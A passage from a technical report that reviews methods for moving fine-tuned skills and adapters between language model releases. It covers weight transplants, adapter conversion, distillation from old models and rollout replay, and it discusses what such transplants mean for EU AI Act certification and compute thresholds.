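4. With Ũ = P_U U_s and Ṽ = P_V V_s, compute ΔW_t = Ũ(Ũᵀ ΔW_s Ṽ)Ṽᵀ.

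The conversion took about six minutes on one graphics card and nine on another, so the cost would hardly stop anyone from trying it.

The alignment in step 3 provides no evidence that the two models' directions correspond. Because the columns of U_s are orthonormal, setting P_U = U_tU_sᵀ gives P_U U_s = U_t exactly for any two models, however unrelated. Step 4 then becomes the projection formula when the matrices have the same shape. For models of different widths, the printed formula multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes, so the code must do something else. Substitution would be the natural choice, but the paper doesn't specify what the code does.

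Comparing activations, as Theseus does, gives better information about which directions in the two models correspond. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) runs the donor and recipient on the same prompts, finds the main directions in each model's activations and fits a map between them. Dinh and colleagues also fit their map to paired activations, because differences between two models' weights don't directly show how their features correspond.

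Matching layers by name is another weakness. If the donor has 36 layers and the recipient 28, the adapter's changes to the donor's last eight layers are lost, and layer 20 may be at a different stage of processing in each model. In *SuperAI* (2026), which trains a connection between two models, a Llama recipient improved by 4.4 points with poorly matched layers and by 7.5 with the best-matched ones.

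Keeping 320 directions may also discard most of the adapter. Xia and colleagues cite earlier studies to argue that 320 directions hold over 99% of a base matrix's squared size. Even if this is true of their models, it doesn't show how much of the adapter lies along those directions. In their example of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, an adapter unrelated to the base's directions would keep on average (320/3,072)², or 1.1%, of its squared size. Real adapters are probably somewhat related to those directions, but Farhadzadeh and colleagues note that an adapter can strengthen features with very small singular values, which truncation removes first.

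### How much of the trained gain survived

Xia and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The table gives the recipient's accuracy with no adapter, with a ported adapter and with an adapter trained directly on it.

| Recipient | Test | Untouched | Ported | Trained directly |
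|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Challenge | 68.38 | 70.65 | 70.82 |
| | ARC-Easy | 82.60 | 83.31 | 82.29 |
| | OpenBookQA | 72.60 | 72.60 | 72.00 |
| | HellaSwag | 56.57 | 56.67 | 60.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ARC-Challenge | 71.44 | 75.20 | 73.55 |
| | ARC-Easy | 82.69 | 82.89 | 83.45 |
| | OpenBookQA | 71.20 | 71.20 | 72.20 |
| | HellaSwag | 52.54 | 52.54 | 51.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC-Challenge | 81.29 | 81.30 | 81.72 |
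| | ARC-Easy | 90.61 | 90.63 | 90.61 |
| | OpenBookQA | 80.00 | 80.00 | 80.20 |
| | HellaSwag | 60.40 | 60.28 | 61.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 73.38 | 73.72 | 74.57 |
| | ARC-Easy | 84.83 | 84.85 | 84.85 |
| | OpenBookQA | 74.40 | 74.60 | 75.00 |
| | HellaSwag | 49.80 | 49.95 | 51.80 |

Averaged over all sixteen rows, the ported adapters add 0.48 points and the trained ones 0.84, so porting seems to recover 57% of the gain from training. (The paper reports average relative gains of 0.848% and 0.976%, but its table gives 0.67% and 1.32%.) About four-fifths of the ported gain comes from Llama and Gemma on ARC-Challenge. Without those two rows, porting adds 0.12 points and training 0.64, so porting recovers 18%.

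The ported adapter changes the score by no more than 0.2 points in twelve of the sixteen rows, and in four of those the score is identical. One would expect this if the conversion had shrunk the adapter to almost nothing. HellaSwag is the most informative test for Llama and the two Qwen models because direct training helped them most there. It added 2.4 points on average, while the ported adapters added 0.04.

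Xia and colleagues attribute the differences between model pairs to architecture, and recommend donors whose attention and activation functions resemble the recipient's. Their results don't fit this explanation well. They describe Gemma as different from the other models, yet its adapters improved Llama by 2.63% on average, more than those from Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.66%). Adapters from Qwen2.5-3B, which they group with Llama, made Llama slightly worse.

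### Whether the gains reflect a skill

The two large gains on ARC-Challenge could still be evidence that something useful transferred between model families. But the paper doesn't report repeated runs, and the test has only roughly 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing scores on the same questions can be more precise, depending on how many answers changed, so Gemma's gain of 3.8 points may well be more than chance, though Llama's gain of 2.3 is less certain.

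Xia and colleagues also did not test random adapters of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues did with full weight differences and Ji and colleagues with single directions. A small arbitrary change might alter which answer a model prefers on close questions and sometimes raise its score. The nearest control that Xia and colleagues ran resizes the adapter's matrices to fit the recipient without aligning them. In the transfer from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama, the resized adapter scored 83.20% on ARC-Easy, a gain of 0.60 points over the untouched model. Cross-LoRA gained 0.71, so alignment contributed almost nothing there. On ARC-Challenge, the resized adapter scored 68.20%, slightly below the untouched model, which is the best evidence that alignment matters.

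Answer format could also explain gains of this size. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), which scores each answer option by its likelihood, reports 43.94% on ARC-Challenge for Qwen2.5-1.5B without an adapter. Xia and colleagues report a starting score of 73.38% for a model of the same name. Their model is instruction-tuned and the other may not be, but the gap shows how much a score can depend on the model version and how the questions are asked. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* also reports ARC-Challenge scores for four kinds of adapter trained only on OpenBookQA. Two lowered accuracy by less than a point, but the other two raised it by 2.9 and 1.6 points, so an adapter can produce a gain like Llama's without containing a skill specific to ARC-Challenge.

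*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It added a trained vector to each layer's activations, using the same vectors for every input, and tested 18 models on tasks that included ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, while an ordinary rank-8 adapter reached 74.5%. Because a fixed vector can't hold a separate procedure for each kind of question, most of the improvement on such tests probably comes from getting a model to use what it already knows or to answer in the expected form. Even a perfect transfer of an adapter that did this would be weak evidence that a transfer can give the recipient a skill it lacks.

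A limited search of research papers in October 2026, which didn't cover code repositories or company blogs, found no comparison of Cross-LoRA with random adapters, no independent replication on language models and no test on tool use. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) uses Cross-LoRA's alignment step as the basis for a proposal to protect test questions, but it cites the original results as support. The nearest independent evidence concerns LoRASuite, a related method that maps an adapter's weights and then briefly retrains it. In Chen and colleagues' implementation, the mapping alone performed poorly on the upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini.

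Another training-free approach is to design an adapter that needs no conversion. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) uses an adapter that takes a summary of the model's attention patterns as input, because these patterns are similar across language models. The patterns contain information about syntax, so the method is more promising for analysing sentences than for choosing and calling tools.

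A convincing test of a ported agentic adapter would start with a recipient model that performs poorly on multi-step tool use even in its best prompt format. It would compare the ported adapter with a random adapter of the same size in every layer, and with an adapter ported the same way from an unrelated task. If all three helped about equally, the gain would have little to do with the donor's skill. An adapter trained directly on the recipient would show how much improvement was possible, and the comparison would be informative only if the recipient performed much better with that adapter than with none.

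## Carrying a skill over with some retraining

Developers who can do some training can use the old weight difference or adapter as a starting point, or use the old model to train the new one. The evidence for these methods is better than for conversion without training, but most of them require more than a saved file of weights. They also need the training data, a working copy of the old model, or the text it generated during training.

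### Fine-tuning after the transplant

Lin and colleagues took the weight differences from maths fine-tuning on one OLMo 2 checkpoint and added them to another, which often gave poor results when the two checkpoints were far apart. They then fine-tuned each of these transplants on the same 220,000 maths examples that had produced the differences. The table gives the GSM8K scores after this fine-tuning, where τ1 is again the difference learned on M1.

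| GSM8K after fine-tuning | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from τ1 | – | 56.9 | 62.8 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Started from τ2 | 50.1 | – | 62.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| Started from τ3 | 48.5 | 57.6 | – | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Started from τ4 | 48.2 | 56.7 | 63.7 | – | 77.2 |
| Started from τ5 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 63.5 | 76.2 | – |
| No transplant | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

All 20 transplants finished above direct fine-tuning, by 0.5 to 6.9 points. Even the worst matches caught up after fine-tuning. M5 went from 19.6% to 78.6% with τ1, and from 77.1% to 77.2% with τ4. A transplant's initial score is therefore a poor guide to its final one, and a developer with several old differences doesn't need to choose among them carefully.

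Part of the advantage may come from more training. Each run lasted 30,000 steps of eight examples, or about one pass through the data. A transplant had the donor's pass as well as its own, and Lin and colleagues don't report direct fine-tuning for twice as long. This matters less to someone who already has the old difference, because they don't have to run the donor's pass again. The transplants also learned faster, and the extra maths training doesn't seem to have made the model less general. On three tests outside the training set, M5 with τ4 scored 28.2%, 46.4% and 82.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 26.2%, 48.5% and 81.8% without the transplant.

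For a model with regular new releases, Lin and colleagues propose repeating the procedure each time. Let M₁ to Mₙ be the successive base models, Mᵢ* the fine-tuned version of Mᵢ, and FT ordinary fine-tuning. Their algorithm has five lines:

1. M₁* ← FT(M₁). Fine-tune the first base model as usual.
2. For i = 2 to n, carry out lines 3 and 4.
3. Δᵢ₋₁ = M*ᵢ₋₁ − Mᵢ₋₁. Subtract the previous base model from its fine-tuned version.
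4. Mᵢ* ← FT(Mᵢ + Δᵢ₋₁). Add this difference to the new base model and fine-tune the result.
5. Return M₁* to Mₙ*.

From the second release on, each difference contains the training from all earlier releases. Lin and colleagues compared this approach with using only a difference learned from scratch on the previous checkpoint.

| GSM8K | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
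| Previous checkpoint's difference, then fine-tuning | 62.7 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Iterative recycling | 67.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |

Carrying everything forward clearly helped M3, which had benefited from three rounds of fine-tuning instead of two, but made no real difference to M4 or M5. M5 scored 77.5% after five rounds, compared with 78.6% using the badly matched τ1 and one more round. The test has about 1,300 questions, so gaps of a point or so can be chance, but the results show no sign that the benefit keeps growing with each release.

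Tang and colleagues found that a transplanted skill lost some of its value after more fine-tuning. Their extra fine-tuning taught the model new documents, whereas here the model practises the same skill again. A developer who wanted to reuse an agent this way would have to keep its training tasks and tools working for every release.

### Repairing an old adapter

*ReLoRA* applies the same idea to adapters, and begins by measuring how much worse they work as the base model changes. The researchers trained an adapter for MMLU on Llama 3.1 8B. They then continued pretraining the base model on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn, with 6,000 steps on each, and attached the old adapter after every stage. It always did worse than on the original base but better than no adapter. Although the last of the four updated versions had the most extra pretraining,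 the adapter worked best on it, perhaps because news resembles Llama's original training data.

To repair an adapter, ReLoRA builds a starting point from two ingredients:

start = α × (compressed change in the base model) + β × (old adapter)

The first component is the weight difference between the old and new bases, reduced to the adapter's rank. A search tests 20 pairs of α and β on 512 labelled examples, using earlier results to choose the next pair. Retraining then has two stages, with a penalty that keeps the adapter close to its starting point and is ten times weaker in the second stage.

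The best values of α and β can be far from 1. On 20News, a test of sorting documents into 20 topics, accuracy was 35.6% with α = β = 1 and 77.2% with α = 0.6 and β = 1.9, so the old adapter worked best at almost double strength. The α term is surprising because the new base already contains all of its own change, and adding part of it again pushes the weights further in the same direction.

On six classification and question-answering tasks, ReLoRA averaged 89.9%, compared with 89.2% for copying the old adapter and fine-tuning it, and 88.8% for training a new one. The reported gain in speed is larger. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, while a new adapter took 71. The new adapter's final score was only 91.6%, so it probably spent much of that time gaining the last point or so, and a lower target would probably have shown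 a smaller speedup.

ReLoRA saves time but still retrains on the full labelled set, which ranges from 11,000 examples for 20News to 550,000 for the largest task. The main experiments simulate a new release by training a rank-64 adapter into the old base. A real release could change much more, and ReLoRA cannot handle different matrix shapes.

LoRASuite (2025) maps an old adapter's weights onto a new model and then briefly retrains the adapter. Chen and colleagues tested it by moving adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, using their task of predicting which of 15 tags a user would give a film. The old model with its personal adapter scored 57.0%. The mapped adapter scored 8.9% on the new model, far below the new model's 26.3% with no adapter. Fine-tuning the mapped adapter on up to 100 labelled examples raised its score to 26.2%, still lower than a fresh adapter scored after the same fine-tuning.

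The mapping had produced unusually large weight changes. LoRASuite's released code didn't support this pair of models, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper's equations. Their result is a reason for caution about this one upgrade, but it doesn't show whether the method works in general.

### Using the old model as a teacher

A developer can avoid the problem of matching weights by training a new adapter to reproduce the old model's answers. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, had cloud companies in mind, which may host thousands of customers' adapters without being allowed to keep the data behind them. Their method runs as follows:

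1. While training the original adapter, train a second one as a filter that learns to distinguish real task inputs from invented ones. Keep the filter and five examples of the task.
2. When a new base model arrives, show it the five examples and have it write more.
3. Throw away the inputs that the filter recognises as invented, and continue until there are as many as in the original training set.
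4. Have the old model, with its adapter, answer the remaining inputs.
5. Train an adapter for the new model on those answers.

The researchers typically used about 250 invented examples, and each transfer took around 10 hours on one V100 graphics card. The table shows average accuracy on BBH, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU.

| Donor → recipient | BBH: donor with adapter | BBH: recipient alone | BBH: after transfer | MMLU: donor with adapter | MMLU: recipient alone | MMLU: after transfer |
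|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → Llama-2-13B | 43.3 | 37.9 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Gemma-2B → Gemma-7B | 31.8 | 37.8 | 43.6 | 42.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-7B → Gemma-7B | 43.3 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 |

The two models in the last row come from different families. This is possible because only text passes between them, and each can tokenize it in its own way.

Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the recipient scores higher than both the donor and its own earlier result. Matching an adapter trained on the real data would be a stricter standard, but this comparison doesn't include one. The Gemma result also suggests that not all of the gain is skill. Gemma-7B rose from 37.8% to 43.6% on BBH after learning from a smaller model that scored only 31.8%. The smaller model may have been better at a few of the tasks, or the larger one may mostly have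 learned how to present its answers.

Heirloom, which Chen and colleagues designed for phones, also uses the old model as a teacher. A phone may still have the films a user once tagged but not the tags, and it may lack the memory to load two base models together. Heirloom first runs the old personal model over the stored film descriptions and records a probability for each tag:

p(tag) = exp(z_tag) / sum over all 15 tags of exp(z)

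Here z is the model's score for the first token of a tag. The phone then unloads the old model and trains an adapter on the new one to give the same 15 probabilities. The two models can have different vocabularies, since they only have to match on the tags. The records take up 30 bytes per film.

| Film-tagging accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B → Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini → Phi-4-mini |
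|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with general tagging adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Heirloom, using stored films | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Heirloom, using invented films | 53.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| Retraining with the user's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

Heirloom kept the old model's accuracy on all three of these upgrades, where plain addition was impossible or covered only some of the matrices. Chen and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never seen the user's data, a control that many transplant studies lack. Accuracy fell to about 43% or 44% each time, so the benefit comes from what the old adapter had learned about the user, not just from extra training on film descriptions.

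The teacher has an advantage on the stored films because it was trained on them. It reproduces many of the user's original tags, so the adapter retains much of the labelled data even after the phone deletes the labels. Invented films lack this advantage and gave slightly worse results. Filtering them as Trans-LoRA does changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 points.

Heirloom can take more computation than ordinary retraining. For the 4B model, a transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery, while retraining with labels took 10 minutes and used 5%. The method is useful because the labels are no longer available for retraining.

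Heirloom also tends to reproduce the old model's mistakes. In a test of writing headlines in a user's style, the old 4B model scored 13.4 for overlap with the user's own headlines and Heirloom scored 13.6, but retraining on the real headlines reached 14.6.

One result from Chen and colleagues seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. After the smaller update from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Chen and colleagues tried starting from a copy of the old personal adapter instead of the new model's general tagging adapter. This lowered the accuracy of labelled retraining by 1.0 point and of Heirloom by 5.1. In the Phi upgrade, accuracy fell by more than 4 points with either method when training started from the old adapter's matrices that still fitted the new model.

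The results probably differ because the teams used different baselines and had different amounts of data. Lin and colleagues compared against a base model with no maths fine-tuning, and they had 220,000 examples to correct a bad match. Chen and colleagues compared against a model that could already tag films, and each user supplied fewer than 200 examples. An old weight difference seems to be a good starting point when plenty of training follows, but a risky one otherwise.

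### Transferring the change in a donor's probabilities

Ordinary distillation has a drawback when the recipient is better than the donor, because the donor's answers reflect both its training and the weaker model it started as. In *Proxy OPD*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to pass on only the effect of the training.

Their method needs two donor checkpoints, from before and after reinforcement learning. The recipient writes its own answers to a set of prompts. At each token, both donor checkpoints read the text so far, and the method computes how much training changed the donor's probability for every possible next token a:

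d(a) = log p_after(a) − log p_before(a)

The recipient then learns to favour tokens with a high d, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its own original probabilities q₀. If κ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result at a given point in the text is

q(a) ∝ q₀(a) × exp(d(a)/κ)

Taking logarithms turns this into log q₀ + d/κ, plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This expression has the same form as θ_recipient + λτ, with 1/κ as the scaling coefficient, but it adds a difference in behaviour instead of a difference in weights.

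Suppose an agent must choose between searching and answering immediately. Training raised the donor's probability of searching from 20% to 40%, and the new model already searches 50% of the time. Plain distillation would pull the new model down to 40%, even though training made the donor search more. With κ = 1, Proxy OPD doubles the weight on searching and multiplies the weight on answering by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. After rescaling, the new model searches 73% of the time, or 62% with κ = 2.

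The experiments covered maths, code and instruction following. The table shows average accuracy on four maths competitions for the recipient, Qwen3-8B, which scored 17.3% before any transfer.

| Donor | Donor before training | Donor after training | Recipient: plain distillation | Recipient: Proxy OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.5 | 25.5 | 28.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.0 | 46.5 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
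| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 45.2 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

The recipient outperforms its teacher in every row. The last row most closely resembles moving a skill to a new release, because the donor belongs to an older generation. The result in that row also exceeds the 44.5% that Qwen3-8B reached after 400 steps of its own reinforcement learning.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks. The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B was Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a public model that other developers had made using several datasets and kinds of training. Its d therefore reflects more than reinforcement learning, and much more training than 400 steps. Fu and colleagues also ran the Qwen3 models in "non-thinking" mode, which turns off the long reasoning that Alibaba had already trained into them. Some of the gain may come from turning it back on.

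A token-by-token comparison gives better evidence that d captures the right thing. Fu and colleagues compared the small donor's d with the changes that direct reinforcement learning made to Qwen3-8B and found a median correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the signal that plain distillation uses.

Transfer saves time only when more than one model reuses the same donor. Transferring from the 4B donor to Qwen3-8B took about 25 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, while direct reinforcement learning took 165 hours. But training the donor had taken 193 hours, so the whole procedure is slower than direct training for one recipient and faster for two or more. Matching the quality of direct training took a longer donor run of 459 hours, which saves time overall only from the fourth recipient onward.

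As with ported adapters, passing the skill through a chain of models can lose some of it. Transferring it from the 4B model to the 1.7B model and then to the 8B model gave 43.9%, compared with 47.5% when it was transferred directly from the 4B model to the 8B model.

### Training on archived rollouts

During reinforcement learning, a model writes millions of answers, called rollouts, which developers usually discard after each update. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems for 1,000 steps and saved the 4,096 answers from each step. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the saved answers in their original order, with one update per batch.

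The second run reproduced the original learning curve almost exactly. On four benchmarks, the average gap between the two runs was 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The archive contained wrong answers as well as right ones, and the second run used no rewards.

It works because fitting a batch pulls the model towards the version that wrote it. Later versions were right more often, so a model that copies everything they wrote, including mistakes, becomes right about as often. When Sheng and colleagues fitted the saved batches from newest to oldest, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as training reached the older batches. Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved answers instead reduced accuracy almost to zero by step 100.

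Retraining on the last batch alone is often enough to carry the skill over. On a set of logic puzzles, the untrained model was 71.9 points behind the one trained with reinforcement learning, averaged over different numbers of attempts. Repeated training on the final batch cut the gap to 0.9 points. But a smaller model learning grade-school maths needed the last 50 batches to come equally close. In a maze-navigation task, the model from the original run solved 25.2% of mazes on the first try. A model retrained on the last batch solved only 15.7%, but with the last ten batches it solved 24.7%.

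All of these models relearned from their own rollouts. Sheng and colleagues also trained a different model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on the archive from the 1.7B run. It did about as well on two maths tests as it did when trained on fresh answers from the final 1.7B model. This shows that an archive can replace a running donor. But the recipient was a smaller model of the same generation, and a developer would normally want to move a skill to a better model.

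Training a strong new base model on a batch of an older agent's outputs could hold it back. A perfect fit to those outputs would be a copy of the older agent, so with enough training the new model would come to resemble it. Proxy OPD tries to avoid this by measuring change relative to each model's own starting point. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same upgrade.

### What the first training run must leave behind

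| Method | What someone must have kept | New architecture | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, then fine-tune | Weight difference, training examples | No | Only with changes to the vocabulary matrices |
| ReLoRA | Adapter, old base weights, labelled examples | No | No |
| LoRASuite | Adapter, old base weights, some labelled examples | Poor result on Phi | Poor result on Phi |
| Trans-LoRA | Running donor, filter, five examples | Yes | Yes |
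| Heirloom | Running donor, preferably with task inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy OPD | Running donor from before and after training, prompts | Yes | No |
| Rollout replay | Rollouts | Yes, on a smaller model | Probably, but untested |

Weights are the easiest thing to keep but the hardest to reuse on a redesigned model, while text is the most portable because any model can read it. Proxy OPD falls between the two. It works across sizes and from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but it needs a shared vocabulary because it compares the models token by token. Qwen3.5's larger vocabulary would rule it out in its present form. Some methods can compare probabilities across vocabularies, but Chen and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they added such a method to Heirloom for headline writing.

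None of these experiments involved an agent using tools, and keeping the necessary materials would be harder for an agent. A film description is a complete input, but an agent's input at its twentieth step depends on its first nineteen actions, so a list of starting prompts is enough only if the harness and all its tools still run. If they do, the new model can act while the donor supplies probabilities for each step.

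Archived rollouts don't have this problem, since they already include the tools' replies. A developer would have to exclude those replies from the training loss so that the new model learned the old agent's actions and not the tools' output. But the rollouts cover only situations the old agent got into, and the new model will get into others. Training the new model on its own attempts is more likely to cover those situations, but it requires keeping the old agent and its working environment for as long as anyone wants to reuse the skill.

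## What transplants would mean for certifying each release of a tool-like model

A certificate for non-agentic tools is hypothetical, but the European Union's AI Act shows some of the problems an assessor would face. The Act regulates AI systems largely by their intended purpose, and general-purpose models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Neither criterion shows whether a model can act as an agent. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine.

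The Act also has a rule for high-risk systems that change after approval. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that this definition doesn't fit general-purpose models well, because such models have no single intended purpose.

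A tool certificate could supply the missing purpose. It could apply to one exact set of weights, identified by a digital fingerprint of the file, and lapse if anyone changed them. This would make clear that nobody has approved the transplanted model, θ_recipient + λτ, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making it.

Ideally, an assessor would also know in advance how far a modification could change the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider calculating a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour, but they know of no technique for doing so and doubt that one will appear soon. An assessor can therefore only test particular modifications.

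### Four kinds of new release

The usefulness of an old agentic weight difference depends on how the developer made the new release. The table assumes that whoever has the weight difference also has the old base model and the donor's harness. Nobody seems to have measured a transplanted agent on long tasks in any of these cases, so the entries are inferences from work on other skills.

| New release | What else the holder would need | What they would still have to train |
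|---|---|---|
| Light continued pretraining | Little or nothing | Perhaps nothing, or a short run to repair losses |
| New version of the same lineage | Time to test several values of λ | Nothing to get roughly the old agent; a new run to match newer agents |
| Fresh pretraining, same architecture | Task examples, or prompts and working tools | Probably most of the skill |
| New architecture | Prompts and working tools, or archived rollouts | A new adapter or a full fine-tune |

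After light continued pretraining, the new base model's matrices still correspond to the old one's, and plain addition has a good chance of working. It may lower accuracy by a few points, as it did when Chen and colleagues copied film-tagging adapters to a refreshed Qwen3-4B. Starting from the old adapter also shortens any retraining. In *ReLoRA*'s test on MNLI, copying the old adapter and fine-tuning it took less than half as long as training a new one to the same accuracy.

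Transplanting to a new version of the same lineage is less predictable. When Cao and colleagues moved Llama 3's post-training to the Llama 3.1 base model, the resulting model's tool-calling scores came within three points of the donor's. But plain addition has had mixed results on finished assistants, and it could damage the new model's other abilities.

If the developer pretrained the release from a new random start, simply adding the old fine-tuning's weight difference should fail, even though the file loads. In Theseus's image tests, converting the difference first recovered at most about half of the gain from direct fine-tuning, and its results on text generation were worse. In a new architecture, many of the old matrices may have no counterpart.

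An old difference can still be useful in these last two cases. Adding it to the old base model recreates the old agent, which can then act as a teacher for the new model. This requires training, but the holder doesn't have to work out again how to make an agent.

Minor updates may seem to need the least new scrutiny, but they are therefore the releases most exposed to agentic weight differences made for older models. Every such difference made for the predecessor may work on a minor update, while none can be applied directly to a complete redesign. An assessor who approved a minor update because little had changed would be relying on the same similarity that makes transplants work. The assessor could require the developer, who knows which kind of release it is, to disclose this.

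### Storing and sharing a difference

A full weight difference for a model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion numbers. At the usual 16 bits each, it takes up 16 GB. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, found that it can be much smaller. For each matrix, they keep only the sign of every entry and one scale α, which starts as the average size of the entries:

compressed τ = α × sign(τ)

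In the first worked example, τ had rows (0.2, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.2). Its entries have an average size of 0.225, so both compressed rows are (0.225, −0.225). Liu and colleagues then adjust the scales until the compressed model's outputs match the original's on 800 short pieces of web text. This takes about ten minutes even for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The table shows how well the method preserved Meta's chat training for Llama 2 7B. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10. The rank-128 version uses about as much memory as BitDelta's.

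| Version of the difference | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.6 | – |
| Full | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| BitDelta | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Strongest 128 directions | 11.8 | 5.85 |
| Strongest 16 directions | 5.1 | 4.99 |

Keeping the sign of every weight change worked much better than keeping only the strongest directions of change. With 16 directions, the chat model was worse at arithmetic than the base model. Someone who made an agent by full fine-tuning therefore can't count on compressing the weight changes to the size of an adapter afterwards.

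The compressed file for Llama 2 7B was 1.24 GB. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 1 GB if every weight took one bit, but BitDelta leaves the vocabulary matrices uncompressed, and these are larger in newer models. With 150,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the two matrices contain 1.2 billion weights and take up 2.5 GB, for a total of about 3.3 GB. Leaving them out of the transplant, as Huang and colleagues did with Breeze, would reduce the total to less than 1 GB. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* proposes a variant with separate scales for rows and columns, which preserves the original difference more accurately.

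BitDelta may work poorly for some agents. Liu and colleagues tested it on chat models and added each difference back to its own base. BitDelta also assigns −α to every unchanged weight. In the coding agent that Yuan and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning had left about 97% of the weights unchanged, so BitDelta would add a small error almost everywhere. Storing only the changed weights and their positions would make more sense for such an agent. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would also take about 1 GB, at two bytes for each value and two for each position.

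An adapter is even smaller. A rank-16 adapter on four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has 16.8 million numbers and takes up 34 MB. All of these files are easy to copy and share, so storage limits wouldn't slow the spread of an agentic difference.

### The cost of a transplant and of a new agent

For large language models of the usual kind, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate training compute as

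C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A transplant takes 8 billion additions, plus as many multiplications if λ isn't 1.

Suppose someone makes a new agent by fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 records of successful tasks, each 20,000 tokens long. One pass over these 200 million tokens takes 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table converts operations into time using one of the Commission's examples, an A100 graphics card that can do 300 trillion operations per second but runs at half that speed. The reinforcement learning row instead converts time into operations, starting from the 165 hours on eight cards that Fu and colleagues needed to train Qwen3-8B on maths. It probably overstates the operations.

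| Work on an 8-billion-parameter model | Operations | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a saved difference | 8 × 10⁹ | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning on 200 million tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | At most about 7 × 10²⁰ | 1,320 |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 million |

At an assumed $2 per hour, the fine-tuning run would cost about $36 and the reinforcement learning run about $2,600. *ReLoRA* cites a lower figure of about four A100-hours for an ordinary adapter. Neither the maths run nor that adapter involved an agent using tools. Agent training can take longer because the graphics cards may sit idle while tools run. Someone also has to build the tasks and decide how to score them, which could easily cost more than the computing time.

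A transplant avoids the training and the preparation, but the new agent still needs testing, and running it on several hundred long tasks will take far more computation than adding the weights. A transplant therefore saves the most work for someone who has no training data or doesn't know how to train an agent, and less for a team that already has its own data and tools.

### The European threshold for modified models

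Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Those duties include documenting the model and summarising its training data. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The rule does not apply to the original provider or anyone acting on its behalf.

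For the 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and the additions in a transplant are about one thirty-trillionth of that. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² operations. The lower threshold makes no practical difference to a transplant.

The guidelines don't make it clear whether the donor's training counts. There are at least three ways to do the calculation:

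| What counts towards the modification | Operations | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the additions | 8 × 10⁹ | No |
| The donor's agentic fine-tuning | About 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²⁰ | No |
| All of the donor's training, including pretraining | At least 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes |

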